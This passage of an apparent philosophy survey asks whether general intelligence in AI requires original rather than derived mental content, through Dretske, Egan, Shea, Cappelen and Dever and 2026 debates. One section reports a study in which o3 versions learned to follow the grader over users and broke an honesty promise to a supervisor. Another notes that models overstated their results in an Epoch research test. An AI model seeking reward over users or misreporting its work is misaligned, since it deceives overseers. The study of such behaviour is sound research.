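| Structural correspondence | Open | Easier to establish | Whether success depends on a match with the world or with word statistics |
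| Dennett's intentional stance | Same kind of content as people, none of it original | Same | How well attributing beliefs predicts behaviour |
| Consciousness-based theories | Only if it is conscious | Only if it is conscious | Whether the system has experiences |

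## 2022 to 2026: whether flexibility and goal-directedness need original content

Theories of content disagree about which machines have original content, and nobody has a test that all their defenders would accept. One way around this is to argue from behaviour. If nothing can pursue goals flexibly without original content, then a machine that pursues goals flexibly must have it, whichever theory is right. The argument about general intelligence needs some such link between behaviour and content.

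### Self-direction and underived meaning

Kyambadde begins with people and animals, which solve new problems without anyone directing them, and traces this autonomy to *qualitative states*, such as feeling hungry, touching something rough or enjoying a taste. On this account, qualitative states give the symbols of mental computation a meaning that comes directly from the world. They also give a creature enough control over its own computation for its actions to be credited to it.

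Kyambadde leaves open the possibility that machines can do this. The thesis extracts an "Analog Principle" for grounding and an "Internal Model Principle", taken from control theory, for control, then describes a simple artificial agent that uses both.

One of the thesis's test cases is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" that played chess well because a person was hiding inside it. Kyambadde counts self-sufficiency among the conditions for general intelligence, and the Turk lacked it because it depended on its operator for every move. If a language model's states have only borrowed meaning, the model depends on people for what those states mean, but that doesn't imply that it depends on them for what it does next. Kyambadde's evidence also concerns how animals achieve autonomy, and there may be other ways to achieve it.

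In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including the grounding of symbols. Bakshi keeps a requirement on the list only if a system without it would be unable to gain competence in some significant class of tasks. An ungrounded system should therefore fail at some such class of tasks, however well it does on existing benchmarks, and results could refute this claim. Bakshi also makes five predictions and specifies what would disconfirm each. Defenders of grounding should state their claim in this form, because saying that a task needed grounding only after a machine has failed at it is not a prediction.

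### Choosing and sampling

Keshet argues from agency. Leaving out a step about free will, the argument is:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible for anything.

Somebody who deliberately deceives a friend acts on a commitment, though a bad one, and we can blame them for it, while somebody who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure isn't acting on a commitment. A language model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, and Keshet thinks it treats neither statement as binding.

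The paper's title, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, refers to how a model produces text. The network gives each possible next token a probability, then a separate procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet correctly says that this is chance and not choice. The randomness isn't what makes a model flexible either, because the model can still solve new problems when engineers have the procedure always pick the most probable token.

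Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several solutions. Keshet holds that they select a solution because it is likely, consistent or high-scoring, without recognising a reason *as* a reason. This may matter for responsibility, but a dog that tries one gap in a fence and then another is pursuing a goal flexibly, and nobody thinks it has to regard its attempts as commitments. Even if step 2 is true, it connects original content with responsibility. A conclusion about intelligence would need the further premise that general intelligence requires the sort of agency that responsibility does.

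### Intelligence as a pattern of behaviour

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, gives reasons not to add this. He later helped to formulate the vector grounding problem, and thinks that some language models may have original content, but he doesn't make such content part of what intelligence is. He wants a notion of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share. It therefore shouldn't favour any species or inner mechanism in advance, or favour evolved systems over built ones. It should also be close to how scientists already use the word, and do some work that "cognition" and "rationality" don't. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough:

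- *general*, or appropriate in many different circumstances;
- *flexible*, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- *goal-directed*, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- *adaptive*, or able to change appropriately in the light of past dealings with the world.

On Coelho Mollo's account, a program that only recognises objects in pictures doesn't qualify because it isn't general, and a lucky success doesn't count. Coelho Mollo leaves "often enough" vague on purpose, expecting borderline cases.

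Block's lookup machine might qualify, but Coelho Mollo replies that he is offering a working guide to real systems, not a definition, so it need not be right about a physically impossible machine. This reply works well for comparing crows with robots. It will not satisfy people who grant that a language model behaves intelligently and want to know whether it *is* intelligent, because they are asking for more than a working guide.

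Coelho Mollo thinks that cognitive science's usual explanation of intelligent behaviour, computation over representations, is too crude. Scientists also use representations to explain habits and perceptual biases, which aren't flexible, so having representations can't be what sets intelligence apart. To behave in very general and flexible ways, a system has to store its representations, reuse them in different circumstances, revise them after experience and combine them in new ways. Representations with a language-like structure are well suited to this, because their parts mean much the same in different combinations. Finding one's way around, or keeping track of who is related to whom, may need only something like a map or a tree diagram, and less flexible behaviour may need less still. Landmarks, written notes and the shape of a creature's body also contribute to intelligent behaviour.

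So he holds that only some forms of intelligence need rich representations, and he finds that need most plausible for *general* intelligence. This at least partly supports the second step of the argument about general intelligence. It doesn't support the third step, because his list covers only what a system can do with its representations, not where their content came from. He mentions original content as a condition that some philosophers put on *cognition*. He thinks AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go, plausibly fails that condition, but his reason for denying that it is intelligent is that it can only play Go.

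### A can-collecting robot and a slime mould

A well-known case shows how much a system can do with very little representation. In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students at MIT built robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. One of the robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected drinks cans. The part of its program that drove it up to a can sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If somebody put a can in Herbert's hand, it took the can as it would any other, although it had no plan for that situation.

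The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no nervous system. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one spread through a maze with food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends until only a tube along the shortest route between the food sources remained. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues found that the mould avoids the slime it has left behind, which keeps it from searching the same place twice. Moulds usually got past a U-shaped trap to reach food. They did much worse if the researchers had covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, because they could no longer distinguish their own trails.

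Herbert is the better counterexample to the originality requirement. If the interrupted beam stands for a can, that is because engineers gave it that job, as with the metal strip in a thermostat. So Herbert was somewhat flexible and goal-directed without any original content. But it learned nothing and did only one thing, so it wasn't adaptive or general.

The mould may have original content. Its trail indicates where it has been, and natural selection presumably explains why it avoids the trail. On Millikan's theory, this could make the trail a representation with original content, even though it lies outside the mould's body. Neither case is close to general intelligence. Both count against the claim that all goal-directed behaviour depends on inner representations, but the argument about general intelligence doesn't need a claim that broad.

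### Rules that work for any content

Behaviour much more flexible than Herbert's seems to need a particular way of processing representations. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, starts with a network that labels pictures. Its step from a pattern of pixels to the label "train" is usually correct, but only because pictures with that pattern tend to show trains, so the step doesn't help the network label cherries. Shea calls a step *content-specific* if it is reliable only because of the particular things its input and output represent.

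If all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, then Abe flies. The same inference works for submarines or taxes. Shea calls it *non-content-specific* because, although the representations have content, the inference is reliable whatever that content is.

The difference matters greatly for flexibility. In one of Shea's examples, an animal should turn left at a lone pine because it saw nearly ripe fruit somewhere else several days ago. Suppose the right move depends on the last six things the animal saw, each of which could have been any of ten. A system with only content-specific steps must handle a million (10⁶) possible sequences separately, while a system that can store what it saw needs six entries in memory and a general procedure for using them.

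General procedures make each decision slower because they search a large memory. Content-specific steps are fast once a network has learned them, but learning them takes a lot of data, and training on a new task can erase what the network learned before. Shea argues that human thought benefits from both and that concepts connect them. Seeing a dog activates the concept *dog* by a content-specific step, and the concept can then be used in any inference about dogs. Networks can also learn general procedures. One network learned to identify who played a certain role in a story, even when the right answer went against the patterns in its training data.

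Shea's distinction poses a problem for the originality requirement. The inference about Abe preserves truth whether the reasoner's representation of sparrows has original content or borrowed content, like the digits in a calculator. So the processing that contributes most to flexibility depends least on where content comes from. Original content has a more obvious role in content-specific steps, which work only if a system's states match particular things. Learning usually produces that match. Dretske's recipe describes this kind of learning, and Ludwig objected that it doesn't explain flexible thought.

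A defender could reply that general rules are useless without true premises, and that a system needs content-specific steps to find out what is true. This is a fair point about a creature that has to discover everything for itself, but a system can also get true premises from an encyclopedia, whose content is entirely derived.

General procedures aren't enough for intelligence. GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John works with many pairs of names, which makes it fairly general in Shea's sense, yet Grzankowski called it a dumb process.

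### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they judge general intelligence by breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires achievements such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and point out that few people reach the third.

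The philosophy site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes writers who judge machines by their performance. They argue that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't demand this of machines. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by arguing that having one only requires being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan remarks in the comments that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument, which they don't discuss.

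Tim Maudlin, also in the comments, raises the problem of lookup tables and then questions the comparison with people. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know that the person has a human brain, and we know that a language model doesn't. Maudlin thinks it is sound reasoning rather than prejudice to take this into account.

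Daniel Story objects to the commentary's definition of artificial general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. The commentary calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers design language models to produce text that seems thoughtful, so treating such text as evidence of thought is circular. He would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law. His objection is strongest when success depends on the impression a text makes on readers. As he admits, it is weaker for computer code, which either runs or doesn't.

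### A proof and a failed invention

Salvaggio's objection applies even less to formal mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct.

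This proof is valid however charitably anyone reads it, and it belongs in the commentary's highest tier if anything does. Finding it also took more than following rules. Lean's rules allow endless pointless steps, so something had to guide the search towards the few useful ones. Alpöge provided part of this guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he directed the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

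But the proof is evidence of great depth in one field and gives little evidence of breadth. Mathematics is also the field in which content matters least to checking results. Lean checks the form of each step, which requires no understanding of what a prime number is, much as Haugeland's automatic formal systems can run without any understanding of what their tokens stand for. So the proof leaves open whether Claude's states are about anything outside mathematics.

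The previous month, the research group Epoch AI had published a much less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the models' methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, Sol would have raised it to 43 and Fable to 40.4. The models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. In the full report, Owen (2026) sums up the early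 evidence on whether AI can automate such research as "No".

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds a similar pattern. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now make progress when success is easy to verify, but in most research it isn't. These results may not last. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

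### What uneven ability can show

An AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do very badly at inventing a training method. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect such unevenness. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, so no single scale can rank all intelligent systems. A machine with a different design will have different gaps in its abilities from those people have. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and optical illusions fool them.

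Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers as an example. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken this to show that classifiers don't grasp what they classify. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor excellent results on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

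Epoch's result isn't evidence that the models lack original content. Most people would also fail to invent a good training method, and nobody would conclude this about their thoughts. Uneven performance would support the originality requirement only if the models failed where original content is missing. There is some sign that they do, since models do best at mathematics and programming, where automatic checks don't depend on anyone's opinion and where original content is easiest to attribute to them under teleosemantics.

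A simpler explanation is that frequent and accurate feedback helps a system to learn, whatever its states are about. According to teleosemantics, the same feedback also helps to give the states their content, so good performance and original content would tend to occur together even if the content contributed nothing to the performance. To separate the effects of content from those of good feedback, researchers would need a system that had one without the other. If content comes from feedback, as these theories hold, such a system would be hard to find.

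### Where a machine's goals come from

The argument about general intelligence begins with behaviour that is both flexible and goal-directed. A machine can get a goal from its prompt, as when a user asks it to book a train to Leeds. Training can also give it a goal, meaning a lasting tendency to bring about a certain result regardless of the prompt. Living things have goals rooted in their own needs, since an animal that stops looking for food will die.

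Current AI systems don't have such needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the systems' makers impose their goals, but still call the systems intelligent, because their definition of intelligence doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. According to the *Nature* commentary, likewise, "intelligence does not require autonomy". It compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly but only when asked.

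Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations. He says that if this is right, language models could never be generally intelligent, though he leaves open whether it is right. But this conclusion about language models doesn't follow from the premise. A coding agent fixing a fault may decide to write a test first, which is a new goal even though it serves the user's. Flexible behaviour requires such new goals. It is less clear that it requires new *ultimate* goals, since people don't choose to need food.

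A system's goals and its content can also have different origins. A courier delivers parcels because an employer wants them delivered, but the courier's thoughts about the streets are the courier's own. A machine could likewise use states with original content to pursue goals that others set. This is impossible only if content itself depends on needs, as in Cojocariu's objection about the hungry frog.

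*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied a very simple goal, reaching a target on a grid, and compared a language model agent's moves with the best possible ones. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the grid, but stayed much the same when researchers changed the grid without making it harder. The study also examined the model's internal representations, because its framework doesn't attribute goals on the basis of behaviour alone.

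### Models that follow the grader

The best evidence that training can give a model a goal concerns reward. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

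Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. Simply putting the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because a model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. Instead, the team trained each model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The team then measured how often each copy wrote code in the first way. If R is that rate, the gap is

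R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The documents had to cover both parties because models in early trials drew conclusions about one from the other. For instance, a model the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and inferred that the leadership must want it too. The team also tested the finished method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

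They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader over users or developers grew during the run, while preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

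This goal didn't come from the prompt, and the developers didn't intend it. The study doesn't determine whether the models pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and its results apply only to the kinds of task it tested. But they show that training can produce a tendency that works across different tasks and adjusts to new information about how to succeed.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on that representation. They report Anthropic's finding that altering the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If training strengthened such states because they tracked what the grader would reward, those states are good candidates for original content on Dretske's theory. They are better candidates than states about rain, because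 the reward depends directly on the grader and not on what people have written about it. The same argument does not cover what the o3 versions believed about promises or Python, which they learned from documents.

### States that resemble intentions

Following a goal isn't quite the same as intending something. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams, who proposed the tests for structural correspondence, distinguishes intentions from beliefs. My belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match what is in the fridge, whereas if I intend to put beer there, I am supposed to make the fridge match my intention.

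Williams finds some evidence of states that resemble beliefs. In several models, true and false statements produce different patterns of activation, and researchers can shift a pattern so that the model answers as if Paris weren't the capital of France. He also looks for features of intentions, such as directing behaviour, planning and commitment. He concludes that current models have states that are like intentions in some ways and unlike them in others, and doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. For example, the "rabbit" feature that shaped a line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku directed what came next and looked like part of a plan. It is less clear whether the model was committed to the rhyme, meaning that it would have kept to it despite obstacles.

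Goldstein and Levinstein also treat dispositions to act separately from inner representations when they ask whether language models have minds. This is sensible, because a state could have original content without guiding action, and an engineer could install a state that guides action but has only derived content. Keshet would say that even a state with all of Williams's features isn't a commitment unless it has meaning for the model itself. But a model doesn't need commitment in that sense to work steadily towards a goal.

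### The choice this evidence forces

Either systems that can do all this have original content, or flexible, goal-directed performance doesn't require such content, or their performance isn't intelligence.

Someone who thinks current machines have original content can keep the originality requirement as a claim about how intelligence works, but the requirement then no longer excludes those machines. Performance alone can't support this position, because that argument would assume the disputed link between behaviour and content. The position needs support from a theory of content, and that support is stronger for a model's states about proofs, programs and graders than for its states about rain.

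Someone who thinks that flexible performance doesn't need original content can accept the evidence without settling any dispute about content. Shea's general procedures make this position plausible, since they work equally well on borrowed content. The position is harder to defend for systems that must find things out for themselves, because their learning has to match inner states to the world. The known ways of doing that also tend to produce original content, at least according to Dretske.

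Maudlin and Salvaggio deny that such performance amounts to intelligence. No behaviour can refute their view, so it predicts nothing about what machines will be able to do. It also conflicts with Coelho Mollo's reasons for defining intelligence by behaviour, though these concern what is useful to scientists and don't rule out a stricter meaning of the word. Maudlin's lookup table, like Block's, doesn't support a requirement of original content in particular.

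One can postpone the choice by saying that current systems aren't flexible enough yet. Epoch's results give this reply some support, but only if its defenders say how much flexibility would be enough and apply the same standard to people. The choice can also differ from one ability to another. A model might have original content about the programs it writes and only borrowed content about the weather, and perform well on both.

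## 2025 and 2026: whether original content explains anything more

Two hypothetical machines pick tomatoes in neighbouring greenhouses. When either machine's camera faces a ripe tomato, an inner state, S, becomes active and makes the arm reach out. The first machine, the *trained picker*, spent a season reaching more or less at random. A sugar test on each fruit determined its reward, and S gained control of the arm because it tended to occur when the fruit was ripe. The second machine, the *hand-set picker*, left the workshop this morning. Its engineer, who had never heard of the trained picker, measured a few thousand tomatoes and set every connection by hand. By coincidence, the two machines have exactly the same wiring, including the mechanism for learning from reward.

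On Dretske's theory, S has original content in the trained picker, but in the hand-set picker its content comes from the engineer. The theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to language models gives much the same result, because it also requires a history of selection. But the two machines pick the same tomatoes and make the same mistakes. If general intelligence requires original content, a difference like this could determine whether a far more capable machine is intelligent, though several writers argued in 2025 and 2026 that it can't.

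### Whether content does any of the work

In 2025 Largo, a philosopher at the University of Luxembourg, argued in the journal *Synthese* against basing intelligence on representation. He opposes a view he attributes to Dretske and Grzankowski, that a system is really intelligent only if it has states with content and that content helps cause its behavior. An earlier version of his case, *Rethinking intelligence*, argues against each condition separately.

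The first argument is that researchers disagree about what mental representations are and whether they form a natural kind, so treating them as part of intelligence makes intelligence just as doubtful. The neuroscientist John Krakauer describes intelligence as "competence without comprehension" and says that comprehension needs representations but intelligence doesn't.

However, people can depend on something while disagreeing about what it is. Nineteenth-century chemists argued over whether atoms were real, even though the substances they studied were made of atoms. So Largo's first argument supports Ramsey's advice to keep representation out of the definition, but it doesn't show that anything behaves intelligently without representations.

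Largo's second argument is that if intelligence requires contents to cause behaviour, and contents never cause anything, then nothing is intelligent, including people. He concludes that the requirement is wrong. In the pickers, a voltage moves the arm, and it would do so whatever S meant. He thinks a structural correspondence between a language model's states and the world wouldn't help, because the match might have no effects of its own. When researchers use a probe to read a fact off a model's activations, he thinks they chose their description of the state because it was useful.

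He takes this last idea from the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that vehicles are real and do all the causing, while researchers attribute content for their own purposes. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* begins with a device that adds. Researchers sort its physical states into types and pair each type with a number. If the states paired with 2 and 3 cause the state paired with 5, and the same holds for other sums, the device adds. The pairing describes how the states cause one another and isn't an additional cause.

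Egan treats theories of the brain similarly. A full theory of vision would specify which mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it takes, and the facts about the surroundings that make the computation useful, such as that a certain state normally occurs when an edge is in view. In her view, such a theory already explains why the animal succeeds. Saying that the state *represents* an edge adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to what people wanted explained, namely how the animal sees. The gloss also lets researchers classify the mechanism's results as accurate or mistaken.

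Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, discusses the old puzzle of what a frog's inner state represents when the frog snaps at a fly. She thinks a researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the catching mechanism works. The choice has limits, since nobody could justify saying that a state represents the Dow Jones index unless the state followed share prices.

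Someone explaining how the pickers find fruit could therefore give the same theory of both and call S "ripe tomato" in both. Egan says the same kind of state might have had a different content or none. She also doubts that a state's evolutionary history helps much to explain how a mechanism works now, and the same would presumably apply to the trained picker's season of practice. If states can be right or wrong only relative to somebody's explanatory purposes, no state has original content, and the originality requirement excludes people too. Dennett's denial of original content had the same consequence.

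### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes this view as an alternative both to realism, on which mental states really represent things, and to fictionalism, on which talk of representation is a useful fiction. Critics doubt that there is room between the two. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's real vehicles and pragmatic contents "uneasy bedfellows". Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that such views misdescribe what scientists do, turn into realism, or turn into the denial that there are representations. Ramsey also opposed defining cognition by representation, so one can reject that definition and still believe in representations.

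In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan denies that she calls content a gloss just to avoid explaining where it comes from. She says that objective facts help determine content and that researchers' goals supplement them. But even without those goals, the objective facts rule out *leaf*, *Tuesday* and nearly everything else as the content of the frog's state. Researchers seem to be choosing among a few ways to refine a rough content that they didn't supply.

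Egan could answer that these are only facts about correlation, and that a correlation contains no mistakes until somebody sets a standard. But according to teleosemantics, the meals of the frog's ancestors have already set a standard, and so have the trained picker's sugar tests. Shea (2019), whose own theory belongs to this family, replies in *Representation in Cognitive Science* to Egan's complaint that the theory leaves contents with nothing to explain. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends the explanatory role of content, and compares Egan's gloss to a way of marketing research.

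A commenter on Egan's blog post raised a different objection, that calling something a prey-catching mechanism, and not just a lot of chemistry, already interprets it, so researchers can't begin with a neutral theory and add the interpretation later. Egan replied that people do use content to describe what they want explained, but that it doesn't follow that the explanation uses content. She seems to be right, since a doctor can explain why a patient sees double by describing a weak eye muscle.

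### What an intervention changes

Grzankowski can answer Largo with Dretske's structuring causes. Largo assumes that content explains behaviour only if it helps to move the arm. But we can also ask why S, and not some other state, is connected to the arm. In the trained picker, S is connected to the arm because S correlated with ripe fruit.

Egan could put the same facts into her theory and leave out the word "content". The defender's best response is that the two explanations don't compete. If having a certain content is the same thing as having gained control by tracking a certain thing, then anyone who describes that history has explained the connection by its content, whatever words they use, just as an explanation of rust that mentions H₂O has mentioned water. However, this response works only for those who already accept a theory like Dretske's, and the history explains why the connection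 exists, not why the arm moved at ten past nine.

Interventions provide more direct evidence that a label such as "black disc" is more than a convenience. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to suit the edited board. A wrong label would have led to wrong predictions about the edit's effects.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT has a mind, but they are less impressed by this sort of research. In their example, researchers construct an image that makes part of a network respond as strongly as possible, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that this part detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers call a snout. Similarly, if a pattern of nerve cells in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were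 thinking about Argentina. They accept that such findings could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument.

The Othello experiments are better evidence than a suggestive picture, but they can't show that *original* content matters, because each edit changed the vehicle and the supposed content together. Testing whether the content's origin makes a difference would require changing the origin while keeping the vehicle the same. The thought experiment about the two pickers does this, and they pick exactly the same tomatoes. So interventions can support the claim that flexible behaviour depends on representations without supporting the further claim that their content must be original.

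### Whether people's content is borrowed too

Cappelen and Dever answer the charge that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality differently. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question, and argue that a system that does such things must also have beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. When critics name something that ChatGPT lacks, Cappelen and Dever ask whether people have it.

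The charge relies on Searle's distinction between intrinsic intentionality and intentionality that depends on observers. On this view, ChatGPT's states are like the French sentence "j'ai grand soif", which is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way.

Cappelen and Dever reply with the case of Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this because she learned words that already had their meanings, so her thought looks as derived as anything in ChatGPT. Even her perceptual beliefs, which seem better candidates for original content, get their content from outside her, because evolution selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things. If Alex still has beliefs, derived intentionality can't prevent ChatGPT from having them.

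Cappelen and Dever conclude that there is as much reason to attribute intrinsic intentionality to language models as to people. One could say that Alex's thoughts are her own because she could decide to use the words differently, but ChatGPT can also use a word in a new sense if someone asks it to. One could also say that beliefs have intrinsic intentionality just because they are beliefs. Cappelen and Dever answer that ChatGPT has beliefs too, so its states must have intrinsic intentionality. That won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs.

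They take "derived" to mean that the content originated outside the system, so S has derived content in both pickers. The sugar test was outside the trained picker, just as the engineer was outside the hand-set one. This is a good answer to people whose only objection is that ChatGPT learned from human writing. Anyone who thinks such learning can't produce thoughts about coconuts has to explain how Alex thinks about quarks.

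But "derived" can also mean that a state has content only if someone interprets it. When Alex sees a ripe tomato, her perception is about the tomato whether or not anyone interprets it. Showing that the same is true of ChatGPT's states requires a positive account of what gives them their content. Cappelen and Dever think that whatever account works for Alex will also work for ChatGPT. Their comparison doesn't settle whether it will, and the theories of content disagree about this.

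### A measure that leaves out history

In April 2026 Kang-Sin Choi of Ewha Womans University proposed a definition of intelligence that makes no use of the distinction between original and derived content. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a system S the score

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

N is the number of outputs the system can produce that can't be predicted from one another. C is the length of a full description of the system. A system *knows* a subject if N can grow without limit while C stays the same.

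For example, adding two n-digit binary numbers can give about 2ⁿ⁺¹ different results, and the base-2 logarithm of that is n + 1. Suppose an adding circuit needs 10 bits of description for each digit, while a program that adds numbers of any length takes 1,000 bits in total. The circuit's score is (n + 1)/(10n), or about 0.1 at any size. The program's score is (n + 1)/1,000, which is about 0.1 for 100 digits and about 10 for 10,000. The program knows addition and the circuit doesn't, even if they give the same answers to every sum the circuit can handle. A table of 100-word conversations like Block's would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

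Choi agrees with Block that the process behind a system's behaviour matters. But two systems with the same wiring always get the same score, so the pickers tie. Choi identifies intentionality with having a fixed mechanism, in a brain or a computer, that produces correct outputs across a subject.

This doesn't show that history is irrelevant, because Choi leaves the question of how a mechanism came to exist to a future theory of *understanding*. He describes his view as a competitor to Searle's, not a refutation of it. Outputs are also correct only relative to a subject that somebody has specified. Reaching for a red balloon is an error if the pickers' subject is ripe tomatoes, but correct if it is red things. Theories of original content are meant to explain what makes one of these the right standard, while Choi takes the standard as given in his definition.

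### A difference that evidence could detect

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks many critics of AI rely on a property that nobody could ever detect. In his 2026 preprint *The Mimicry Trap*, he argues that calling a performance mimicry implies that something is missing, and that critics should say what. One of his examples is Thomas Jefferson's remark about Phillis Wheatley, who published a book of poems while she was enslaved. Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", without saying what a poet had that she lacked.

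Gilestro puts the point in terms of probability. Let E be the supposed essence of real intelligence, and suppose that all the evidence about a system's behaviour and mechanism is equally likely with or without E. If you start out 30% confident that a machine has E, and the evidence has a probability of 0.8 either way, your confidence afterwards should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.3.

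No amount of such evidence will change a critic's mind. Scientists accept things they can't see, such as electrons and dark matter, which affect what they should expect to observe. Gilestro would accept "true semantic content" on the same terms, provided critics specify in advance a test that can be carried out and apply the same test to people and animals.

Searle's causal powers don't meet these terms, because he never says which powers he means. Original content, as Dretske's theory defines it, does better. We can't tell which of the pickers has original content from their behaviour or mechanisms, but we can tell from their records. One machine has a log of a season's sugar tests, and the other has an engineer's notebook. The theory also applies in the same way to rats and people.

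Passing the test isn't enough, because someone could also learn from records which of the pickers had a previous owner. Gilestro therefore also asks critics to explain why the property they care about belongs to intelligence rather than to, say, consciousness or moral status. Dretske's answer was that an intelligent system must do what it does because of what it thinks. This is a reason to care about history only for people who agree that a thought explains an action by explaining how the two came to be connected.

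### Meaning from goals

Pfister tries to explain meaning without requiring any particular history. He defines a representation as a state that depends on other states, and meaning as a function that an agent gives something to reach a goal. For example, a hard enough stone becomes a hammer when someone uses it to drive in a nail.

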